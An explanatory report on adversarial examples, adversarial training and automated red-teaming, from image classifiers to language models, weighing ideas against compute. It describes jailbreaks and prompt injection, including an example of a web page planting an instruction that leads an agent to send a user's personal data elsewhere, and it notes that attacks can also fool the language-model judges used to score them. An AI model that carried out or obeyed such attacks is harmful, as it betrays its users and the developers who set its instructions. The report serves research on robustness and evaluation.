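# Automated red-teaming and adversarial training, from image classifiers to language models: new ideas or more compute?

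## What adversarial inputs are and how the field moved from images to language models

Automated red-teaming uses an algorithm or another model, instead of human testers, to search for a machine-learning model's failures. In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. The ideas behind both methods come largely from work on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of categories, and developers now apply both to the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Both methods build on the concept of an adversarial example, an input deliberately changed, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong.

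Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They randomly picked pictures that AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising photographs, classified correctly. They computed a faint pattern for each picture and added it, and AlexNet then labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale where 1 is the full range of brightness. That is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and a person can hardly see the difference.

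### The attacker's problem

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Most later work fixes the size of the change and looks for the most damaging one. Write x for the image, y for its correct label, f for the model and δ for the change. The attacker's task is then to

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

L is the loss, which ordinary training reduces; it is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a common budget for small colour images, 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack approximates the maximum loss by making repeated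 small changes to the image.

The reason for limiting the change to each pixel goes back to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). A digital image often keeps eight bits per pixel and discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Classifiers do react, and Goodfellow and colleagues explain why using a linear model, which multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. An attacker who shifts every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so at ε = 0.007 the total changes by about a thousand times m. This calculation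 is exact for a linear model, and Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, what they know, how many tries they get and what counts as success. Given a threat model, researchers report two figures for a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs it classifies correctly when nobody attacks, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy at about 100% and the best robust accuracy before their own work at 71%. A robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack can lower it.

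### What the first two papers found

Szegedy and colleagues found that a neural network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, tolerated random noise much better than changes computed to fool it. The network still classified 51% of the digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person can hardly read them. Computed changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

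They also found that a change computed against one network can fool another, which is called transfer. They trained networks on separate halves of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Then they altered test digits just enough to fool a network trained on one half every time, and showed them to a network of the same design trained on the other half. The second network got 5.9% wrong, against 2.4% under random noise of similar strength. When they enlarged the changes by roughly two thirds, its error rose to 43%, against 2.7% for equally strong noise. Transfer was also uneven among models trained on the same data, with error rates from 2% to 87% on digits altered for a different model. So an attacker who works through a substitute model needs larger changes and some luck. But *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) points out that transfer makes it possible to attack a system without access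 to the underlying model.

A computer security group had developed much the same attack a few months earlier. Biggio, Corona and colleagues presented *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017) in Prague in September 2013 and posted it online four years later. The paper outlines a threat model by describing the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability separately. Its attack uses the gradient to change a file or image in the direction that lowers the classifier's score fastest, up to a maximum distance from the original. In a toy example, it made a classifier mistake a handwritten 3 for a 7.

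For a realistic case, Biggio and colleagues used malware in PDF files. The classifier counted about 100 structural keywords in each file. An attacker can easily add keywords but cannot easily remove them without corrupting the file, so the attack was limited to a set number of additions. After 5 to 10 additions, malicious files almost always got past a linear classifier that raised false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files. Biggio and colleagues then repeated the attack without access to the classifier or its training data. The attacker instead trained a substitute on 100 files labeled by the target classifier, and evasion succeeded only slightly less often.

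Neural networks at first seemed much more resistant than the other classifiers in these tests. A network's score is nearly flat far from the boundary between its two classes, so the attack had no direction to follow. The attack succeeded far more often when Biggio and colleagues added a term that steered the search towards files resembling harmless ones, which showed that much of the networks' apparent robustness had come from the weakness of the original attack.

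The standard remedy for that confusion is to test a defence with adaptive attacks, which the tester redesigns or optimises against that particular defence. Static attacks, such as a published list of prompts, are fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that only adaptive attacks with ample computation can support a claim of robustness, and that researchers working on language models had largely dropped this lesson, which those working on images had already learned.

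### What changes with language models

The lesson was lost partly because language is awkward to work with. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones, and they deny in the subtitle that the field is making any progress on language models.

Because text is discrete, an attacker cannot change a word slightly, as they can a pixel's brightness. The gradient, which guides image attacks such as PGD, therefore gives only rough hints about which word to try. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) showed in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the failure of text attacks was poor evidence that a model was safe. The text attacks of the day often failed against models trained to behave well, but brute-force search found inputs that worked where those attacks had failed. When a model also accepted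 images, small changes to the image easily produced the forbidden output.

"Harmful output" has no exact test either. For a classifier, the tester compares the label with the correct one. For a language model, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) writes the attacker's condition as

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True,

where P is the prompt, G is a description of the forbidden content and JUDGE is a function that decides whether the response supplies it. In practice the judge is usually another language model. Rando and colleagues list what goes wrong: many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one; an attack can fool the judge as well; and a defence whose output filter resembles the judge can score almost perfectly without being effective. Two success rates from two different judges are not the same measurement.

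Attacks on language models also have no natural budget. The limit on pixel changes made sense because an image's correct label depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. A language model, however, should withhold instructions for a weapon however the request is worded, so an attacker may use any wording. Role-play, very long inputs, gibberish suffixes and conversations over many turns are all valid attacks, and there is no equivalent of ε for measuring them on one scale.

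Finally, a language model can write the attacks. This report calls it the attacker model, and calls the model that receives the attacks, and may train to resist them, the defender model. Nasr and colleagues recall that, on images, algorithms that needed little compute found attacks far better than any person could. On language models, expert humans were still beating automated methods in 2025, though researchers at OpenAI reported a year later that their own attacker model did better than expert humans.

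Some people doubt that language made the problem harder. They argue that an image classifier must keep labeling guacamole as guacamole and never label a cat as guacamole, whereas a language model only has to avoid producing certain content, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that forbidden knowledge takes many forms, and that a user can break a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. This reply seems right for knowledge, but it is weaker when the forbidden thing is a single action, such as deleting a folder, because a tester can simply check for it.

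### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

The names of the attacks reflect the distinction between content and action. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse, such as advice on making a virus spread more easily. A prompt injection is an instruction that overrides a higher-priority one. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the OpenAI work just mentioned, describes a ranking that puts system and developer instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything that arrives through a tool.

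In a direct prompt injection, the overriding instruction comes from the user. For example, an airline tells its chatbot to discuss only bookings, and a customer talks it into writing poems. This is not a jailbreak, because the poems are harmless, but it does override the airline's instruction. In an indirect prompt injection, someone plants the instruction in material the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the user is the victim. For example, a user asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains an instruction to send the user's personal data elsewhere.

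Usage varies. Nasr and colleagues use "prompt injection" mainly for attacks against the user. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists "direct prompting attacks" and "indirect prompt injection" under separate headings.

The usual measure for all of these attacks is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of single attempts that work or the share of tasks on which at least one attempt works. Wallace and colleagues use the second. The two can give very different figures. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds on about 63% of tasks. Interpreting a success rate therefore requires knowing which definition it uses and how many attempts the attacker had.

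### Timeline

- September 2013: Biggio and colleagues present their gradient attack on classifiers, including malware detectors.
- December 2013: Szegedy and colleagues introduce the term "adversarial examples".
- December 2014: Goodfellow and colleagues publish a one-step attack that is cheap enough to use throughout training.
- 2017: Madry and colleagues build adversarial training on the multi-step attack PGD.
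- 2018: Athalye and colleagues re-test published image defences with adaptive attacks.
- 2019: Eric Wallace and colleagues search automatically for text that triggers unwanted behaviour, work that the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) counts among the early attacks on text.
- 2022: Perez and colleagues use language models to red-team other language models.
- February 2023: Greshake and colleagues describe indirect prompt injection against real applications in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023).
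- 2023: Zou and colleagues combine gradients with greedy search to generate jailbreaks automatically.
- October 2025: Nasr and colleagues re-test 12 defences for language models with adaptive attacks.
- July 2026: Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI trained together with its defenders.

### The unit of compute

Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOPs count total operations, not operations per second. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes 6·N·D FLOPs, where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Bartoldson and colleagues apply this rule to a Llama model with 6.7 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and get about 4 × 10²² FLOPs. Their own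 best CIFAR-10 classifier took more than 10²¹, which is a lot for images 32 pixels square. A data-centre chip of 2024 would need about a month to perform 10²¹ FLOPs at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the speed their estimates imply. Much of the computation goes into the attack, because with ten PGD steps per image, a round of adversarial training takes nine times as many FLOPs as an ordinary round. Studies of language models often count queries to the defender instead, and the number of FLOPs per query depends on the size of the model and the length of the text.

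In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every sample they tried. By 2024 the best CIFAR-10 classifiers correctly classified about seven in ten images under strong attacks. Progress on language models is more disputed. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack than their predecessors, but see hardly any improvement in the worst case. Robustness has improved, at least against the attacks people have tried. Did that improvement come from new ideas or more compute?

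## How to tell the contribution of an idea from that of added compute

Improvements in robustness fall into three categories. A conceptual advance is a new objective, threat model or training principle. Examples are adversarial training and the threat model of indirect prompt injection. A refinement changes the details of a known method, for example by stopping training earlier. Added compute covers longer training, larger models, generated data and more attack attempts.

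Generated data belongs with compute because a model has to produce every extra example, and a developer can get more examples by running more operations. A million pictures from an image generator would be added compute, although the decision to train on generated pictures was an idea. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay on efficiency gains in AI training, instead puts better data under software, together with better algorithms. Where data is counted can change the answer a great deal. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models on combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newer text cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Most of that text came from web pages that researchers had filtered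 more carefully, so in the terms used here the gain was largely refinement.

Attacker models do not fit into one category. An attacker model that finds far more failures in 2026 than those of Perez and colleagues did in 2022 may apply the same idea with a larger network, more training and more attempts, all of which a laboratory can buy. It also benefits from years of general language-model research unrelated to robustness. It is sensible to count the original use of an attacker model as a conceptual advance, to judge any new training method (such as self-play, in which attacker and defender learn together) separately, and to count a version of the same attacker that is larger or makes more attempts as added compute.

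Finding ideas also takes compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations and found that nine took negligible compute to develop. For the rest, the compute used in experiments has grown faster than the amount of compute a dollar buys, which rises about 1.3-fold a year. Some of the progress credited to ideas is therefore due to the compute used to find them.

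### A worked split

Suppose a researcher has an old and a new way of training an image classifier to resist attacks, and tests each at two levels of compute. The figures in this example are invented.

| Robust accuracy (invented) | 1x compute | 10x compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50% | 54% |
| New method | 52% | 60% |

Robust accuracy rises by 10 points, from 50% to 60%. If the researcher adopts the new method first and then adds compute, the method adds 2 points and compute adds 8. If the researcher adds compute first, it adds 4 points and the method adds 6. Both accounts are correct. They differ because a tenfold increase in compute adds 4 points with the old method and 8 with the new one. Of the 10 points, 2 come from the method alone and 4 from compute alone. The other 4 appear only when the researcher has both, which statisticians call an interaction.

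One way to divide those 4 points is to average each cause's contribution over the two orders. The idea then gets (2 + 6)/2 = 4 points, and compute gets (8 + 4)/2 = 6. In game theory these averages are called Shapley values. They always add up to the total, and the calculation treats both causes the same way. But no developer in the example would gain 4 points by adopting the idea, because it adds 2 points on a small budget and 6 on a large one.

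Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this method to language models published between 2012 and 2023. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to better algorithms, depending on which two models they compared. Algorithms accounted for about 41% of the progress from a 2012 network to a 2016 one, but only about 5% from an early 2018 Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) to GPT-2 a year later. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, attributed 25–70% of the progress to algorithms in most cases. Neither study measured robustness.

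### Equivalent compute

A gain of five percentage points may mean more on one test than on another, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues convert gains into compute in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They add the improvement to a model trained with compute C and measure its performance. Then they estimate C′, the training compute a model would need to reach the same performance without the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

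In the invented example, the old method gains 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At 1x the new method leads by 2 points, so its equivalent gain is 10^(2/4), or about 3.2x. At 10x it leads by 6 points, so its equivalent gain is 10^(6/4), or about 32x. The second figure is much less secure because it assumes that the old method would keep gaining 4 points per tenfold increase until it reached 60% at about 316x, far beyond anything the researcher measured.

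The conversion also depends on which method's performance is the target. To match the old method's 50%, the new method would need about 1.8x less compute, not 3.2x, if its slope of 8 points per tenfold increase in compute also holds below 1x. The two figures would agree if both methods had the same slope.

Davidson and colleagues caution that an improvement with an equivalent gain of 5x on one benchmark is not necessarily as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra training compute tends to help on many tasks at once. This applies strongly to defences, since a defence can improve robust accuracy against small pixel changes and do nothing about other attacks.

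### Why the value of an idea depends on scale

Research on AI progress in general has often assumed that an idea saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) combined growth in physical compute with gains in efficiency into one measure, "effective compute", and estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Ho and colleagues estimated that by 2023 algorithms had produced a 22,000-fold gain in language models while physical compute had grown roughly a million-fold, for a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. They warned that they had not directly observed a 22,000-fold gain in their data, and that some innovations might help little or not at all in small models.

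Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the assumption by experiment. They trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token after another, at a range of small sizes. For each design they fitted the curve

L − 1.9 = A·C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, A is a constant and 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no model could get below. The exponent α was 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. Had the exponents been equal, switching to a Transformer would have saved the same proportion of compute at every scale. With these exponents, the saving grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. It nearly doubles with each tenfold increase.

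Gundlach and colleagues found a compute saving of 7.9x at a modest level of performance and 29x at a better one. Extrapolated to the compute of 2017, the saving was about 77x. For 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360x from all the innovations they considered. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from two changes: the switch to Transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. At small scales, they could account for a total gain of less than 100x. The same innovations therefore brought much larger gains to developers with more compute.

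The large figures are uncertain. Commenting on an earlier version of the work, Epoch AI objected that it extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the curve to its measured value at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. They also concede that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better than theirs did. The evidence for an interaction within the range they tested is stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023.

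Patel and Han compared models that all used the same amount of compute, 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Adding a fixed effect for each model design to one for each text collection explained 88% of the variation in the models' scores, which left little room for interaction between the two. This suggests that designs and data contribute fairly independently of each other, but it doesn't show whether either is worth more at a larger scale.

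The choice of baseline also affects how much progress is credited to new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same improved design. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs appears to grow by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. Similarly, a researcher who compares each new defence with a very old one can mistake one idea run with more compute for a series of new ideas.

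All of this evidence concerns ordinary performance. It suggests that ideas and compute could plausibly interact in adversarial training too, but measuring the size of that interaction requires experiments on robustness.

### Four tests

**Two methods at matched compute.** Comparing two methods within one column of the table above gives the value of an idea at that compute budget. The comparison is fair only if the researcher tunes both methods equally well. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and Hall (2025) compared ten optimizers, the rules that adjust a network's parameters during training. Developers of new optimizers had claimed that theirs were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the standard one. After careful tuning of all ten, the fastest group was 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for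 models with 1.2 billion. The advantage of Transformers, by contrast, grew with scale.

Tuning matters at least as much in adversarial training. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found that a slightly different weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's parameters small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. A difference that large could hide the 2-point gain in the invented example, or produce a gain of that size without a new idea. The researcher must also count the compute used for the attacks, since two methods that train for the same number of rounds may run different numbers of attack steps.

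Running one method at increasing levels of compute shows how much the added compute improves results. Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling laws for image robustness rest on measurements of this kind. A flattening curve is hard to interpret, because compute may have stopped helping or the settings that worked for small models may no longer suit large ones. Gundlach and colleagues dealt with this by searching for the best learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) at many model sizes. Even a plain increase in scale can include a new idea about how to use the extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data gave a 3.7x gain at 2023 levels of compute.

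In an ablation, researchers remove one component from the full system, run it again, and credit the component with the difference. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that too many papers propose several changes at once without ablations, when sometimes only one of the changes produced the improvement. Ablations are better at exposing components that do nothing than at dividing credit among those that help. In the invented example, removing the new method from the best system reduces the 10-point improvement by 6 points, and removing the extra compute reduces it by 8. The credit adds up to 14 points because the 4 points that come from combining the two are counted twice.

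The same thing happens with real systems. Gundlach and colleagues tested four changes that developers had made to the Transformer since 2017. Multiplying the savings they measured for each change predicted a total saving of 3.55x, but they measured only 1.33x when they reversed all four together. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may run worse than it did in the Model T because none of the other parts fit it. The guide *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) adds that an ablation on one benchmark is no evidence that the component would help on another.

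One test is whether the idea existed for years before compute made it work. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas can win because they suit the available hardware and software, and that good ideas can look like failures until suitable machines exist. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a large network for each token, is a likely case. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trace it to 1991 and judge that its largest benefits appear in models trained with more than 10²³ FLOPs. Gundlach and colleagues credit it with a constant twofold saving in compute, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later estimates of 7x and 20x savings that grow with compute.

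Even after a long delay, compute may not have been the only thing missing. Mixture of experts also needed new techniques for spreading the work across many chips, according to Sanderson and colleagues. Better evidence comes from running old methods on new hardware and new methods on old hardware. Ho and colleagues describe such an experiment with SAT solvers, programs that look for values that make a logical formula true. Solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019, so algorithms and hardware had contributed about equally. Ho and colleagues also describe how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 digit-recognition network at its original size and cut its errors by 60% with modern training techniques. For attacker models, the equivalent experiment would run the 2022 procedure with a 2026 model and a 2026 procedure with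 a 2022 model.

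## Controlled experiments on images: training classifiers on attacks

CIFAR-10 is well suited to this kind of comparison. Researchers have trained hundreds of robust classifiers on its small images, mostly with the same perturbation budget of 8/255 and the same family of networks. As a result, many pairs of models differ in little more than one component. The leading classifiers all use adversarial training, which took its present form in 2017.

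### The fast gradient sign method

The gradient of the loss with respect to an image is a list with one number per pixel value. A positive number means that raising the value slightly would raise the loss, and a negative number means that lowering it would. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) then changes every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

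x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y)).

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient, and "sign" turns each number in it into +1 or −1. If the loss were exactly linear in x, no other change within the budget would increase the loss more.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They then trained a network of the same kind on ordinary and altered digits, weighted equally, and recomputed the attacks as the network changed. Its error rate on FGSM attacks fell to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error rate on FGSM attacks stayed at 86% or more. So the improvement depended on the direction of the attack's changes, not just their size.

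### Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it for the whole distance. PGD takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y))).

The step size is α. The projection Π moves any value that exceeds the budget back to the nearest allowed value. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget.

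In an invented example, an input has three pixels with brightness values 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 allows the ranges 92–108, 142–158 and 192–208. PGD starts at (103, 143, 207), where the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1), and uses a step size of 2/255. The first update gives (105, 141, 209). The second and third values are now each 9 away from their originals, so the projection sets them to 142 and 208. PGD then computes the gradient again at (105, 142, 208). If the third number in the gradient has become negative, the next update lowers the third value to 206. With the signs of the first gradient, FGSM would go straight to (108, 142, 208) and stop without computing the gradient again.

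PGD could still get stuck at a poor solution, because a neural network's loss has many separate peaks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart but nearly equal in height, and none was unusually high. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network trained to resist PGD would therefore resist all such attacks.

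### The min-max objective

They wrote the goal of training as

min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters and E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is the developer's. In practice the developer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each one against the network as it currently is, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, and starts again with the next batch.

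The attack has to run inside this loop because the worst δ depends on θ. Under Danskin's theorem, the developer can treat δ as fixed when finding which way to adjust θ, provided that δ is the worst change for the current θ. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because the networks are not smooth functions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Even so, the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

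The same experiments suggest that old attacks quickly become useless. After training, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 86.0% of images that PGD had altered to fool an ordinarily trained copy. If the attacks had been computed only once, before training began, the network would probably have stopped learning anything from them long before the end.

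### What Mądry and colleagues found

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet, a common image network, with layers ten times as wide as usual. It was trained on seven-step PGD with steps of 2/255 and tested with up to 20 steps. Robust accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. The same design had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and about eight points less with adversarial training.

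Mądry and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes in three ways, on ordinary images, on FGSM attacks and on PGD attacks. On MNIST they began with a network that had two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks trained on PGD attacks learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every image, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. PGD training worked on larger networks, and the loss on attacked images kept falling as size increased. Making networks larger without adversarial training helped only against one-step attacks. Training on FGSM attacks with a large perturbation budget gave no resistance to PGD, a problem that later work on adversarial training that needs less compute took up.

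This is an extreme case of the interaction in the invented table above, because neither PGD training nor a large network helped much alone. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because each depends on the attack the researchers chose. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks with no settings to tune. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) names three of them: two versions of PGD that maximise different losses, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail.

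RobustBench argues that adaptive attacks take too much time and cannot be standardised, so it restricts the kinds of model it accepts instead. It also publishes a lower score for a model when someone finds a better attack. MeanSparse, an add-on for trained networks, scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowered this to 73.10%.

That left Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model in first place in April 2026, at 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of the clean accuracy that robust models lose, counted 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 list in July 2026, all published between 2018 and 2024. The record is about two years old, and the list has apparently had no new entries since.

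*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) covers the progress before that record. Over six years the best robust accuracy rose from 44%, for Mądry and colleagues' model, to 71%, for a 2023 model by Peng and colleagues. An ordinarily trained network scores 0%. Clean accuracy (accuracy on ordinary images) rose too, from 87% to 93%, so developers did not sacrifice it to gain robustness.

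### A new loss and more photographs

One of the first large jumps on the leaderboard came from TRADES, a new loss function. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a classifier's errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images it gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error is the share it gets right but that lie close enough to the boundary between classes for an attacker to push them across.

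Their toy example shows how the two can conflict. Imagine a line divided into stripes of width ε that belong alternately to two classes. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push every point into the next stripe, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES lets the developer choose between these extremes by minimising

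L(f(x), y) + β · max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ)),

where D measures how much the attack changes the network's predicted probabilities. The first term rewards correct answers on ordinary images, the second rewards stable ones, and β sets the balance.

Zhang and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of about 57%, compared with at most 47% for the defences that Athalye and colleagues re-tested in 2018. On RobustBench, their model scores 53.08%, nine points more than Mądry and colleagues' model.

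The next large gain came from more data. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) took 500,000 unlabeled images from a large web collection, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. They labeled these images with an ordinary classifier, then trained a new network on attacked versions of both sets. This raised the record for accuracy under attack by more than five points.

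Human labels mattered little. On a data set of house numbers, Carmon and colleagues found that extra pictures without labels added 4 to 10 points, within a point of what the same pictures added with their true labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports an independent experiment in which unlabelled pictures brought over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones did.

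In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of the loss from that of the photographs. They trained more than 150 robust models at DeepMind. The comparison below uses a single network design with 36 million parameters.

| Robust accuracy | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra photographs |
|---|---|---|
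| Mądry and colleagues' loss | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| TRADES loss | 51.91% | 59.45% |

The TRADES loss adds 1.1 points without the photographs and 1.0 with them. The photographs add 7.6 points with the old loss and 7.5 with TRADES, so the order in which the two are added makes almost no difference. The gain from TRADES is small but probably real, since ten runs with the old loss varied by only about a quarter of a point. TRADES also lowered clean accuracy by more than two points, so part of its gain came from trading clean accuracy for accuracy under attack.

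The comparison of losses uses nearly equal compute. Debenedetti and colleagues calculate that TRADES needs only 8% more FLOPs when the attack has ten steps. The comparison of data sets is less even, because the runs with extra photographs processed about twice as many images in total. But the runs on CIFAR-10 alone reached their best robust accuracy before they finished, so longer training on the same images probably would not have closed the gap.

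If the TRADES loss is worth one point, something else must explain most of the nine-point jump on the leaderboard. Gowal and colleagues' results with the old loss suggest that the training details explain it. They reached 50.80%, almost seven points above Mądry and colleagues' model, with a slightly smaller network. They stopped training early, keeping the version of the network that did best on a separate set of attacked images. They also cite a finding by Rice and colleagues (2020) that early stopping with the old loss matches the gains credited to TRADES and to a later loss called MART.

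A new loss can easily appear to help when it is tested against a weaker attack. Gowal and colleagues used one such loss, MART, to train a large network that was 71.08% accurate against 20-step PGD but 60.63% accurate against their stronger set of attacks.

### Weight averaging, activation functions and size

After two years of slow progress, Gowal and colleagues raised the record from 59.53% to 65.88% without a new principle. They described the improvement as an accumulation of small factors. One was weight averaging, in which the developer keeps a running average of the network's parameters during training and uses it as the final model. On CIFAR-10 alone, this helped about as much as TRADES did. RobustBench lists another network, WideResNet-34-R, at 61.56% without averaging and 62.54% with it, again a gain of about one point.

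The activation function, the simple operation that a network applies to each intermediate value, was another factor. The usual one, ReLU, has a sharp corner at zero. Gowal and colleagues got the best results from SiLU, a smooth curve of similar shape. They found that other smooth functions did not necessarily help, although earlier researchers had credited smoothness itself. Results also depended on how the team chose and handled the extra photographs.

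The leaderboard shows roughly how much these refinements achieved together. With extra photographs, Gowal and colleagues' network with 36 million parameters reached 62.80%, 3.3 points above the same design with TRADES and photographs alone. Their network with 267 million parameters set the new record of 65.88%, so about half of the total gain came from refinements and half from size. Some refinements also required more training and memory. Debenedetti and colleagues followed a version of this recipe that trains for 400 rounds instead of 100 and takes twice the memory, because it stores two sets of parameters.

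### Generated images and a new architecture

In 2021 researchers began to replace the extra photographs with images from generators trained on CIFAR-10. The scores below come from RobustBench, and all are for WideResNet-70-16, the larger of the two designs above. Gowal and colleagues had reached 57.20% without extra images. Rebuffi and colleagues added a million generated images in 2021 and reached 64.25%. Later that year Gowal and a different group of colleagues used 100 million and reached 66.11%. In 2023 Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% with only 50 million images from newer generators.

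These are comparisons between papers, not true ablations. Rebuffi and colleagues also changed how they cropped and mixed the training pictures, so the first seven points can't all be credited to the first million images. They got a better result, 66.58%, with real photographs. The last improvement is hard to explain by quantity, since Wang and colleagues gained more than four points with half as many images.

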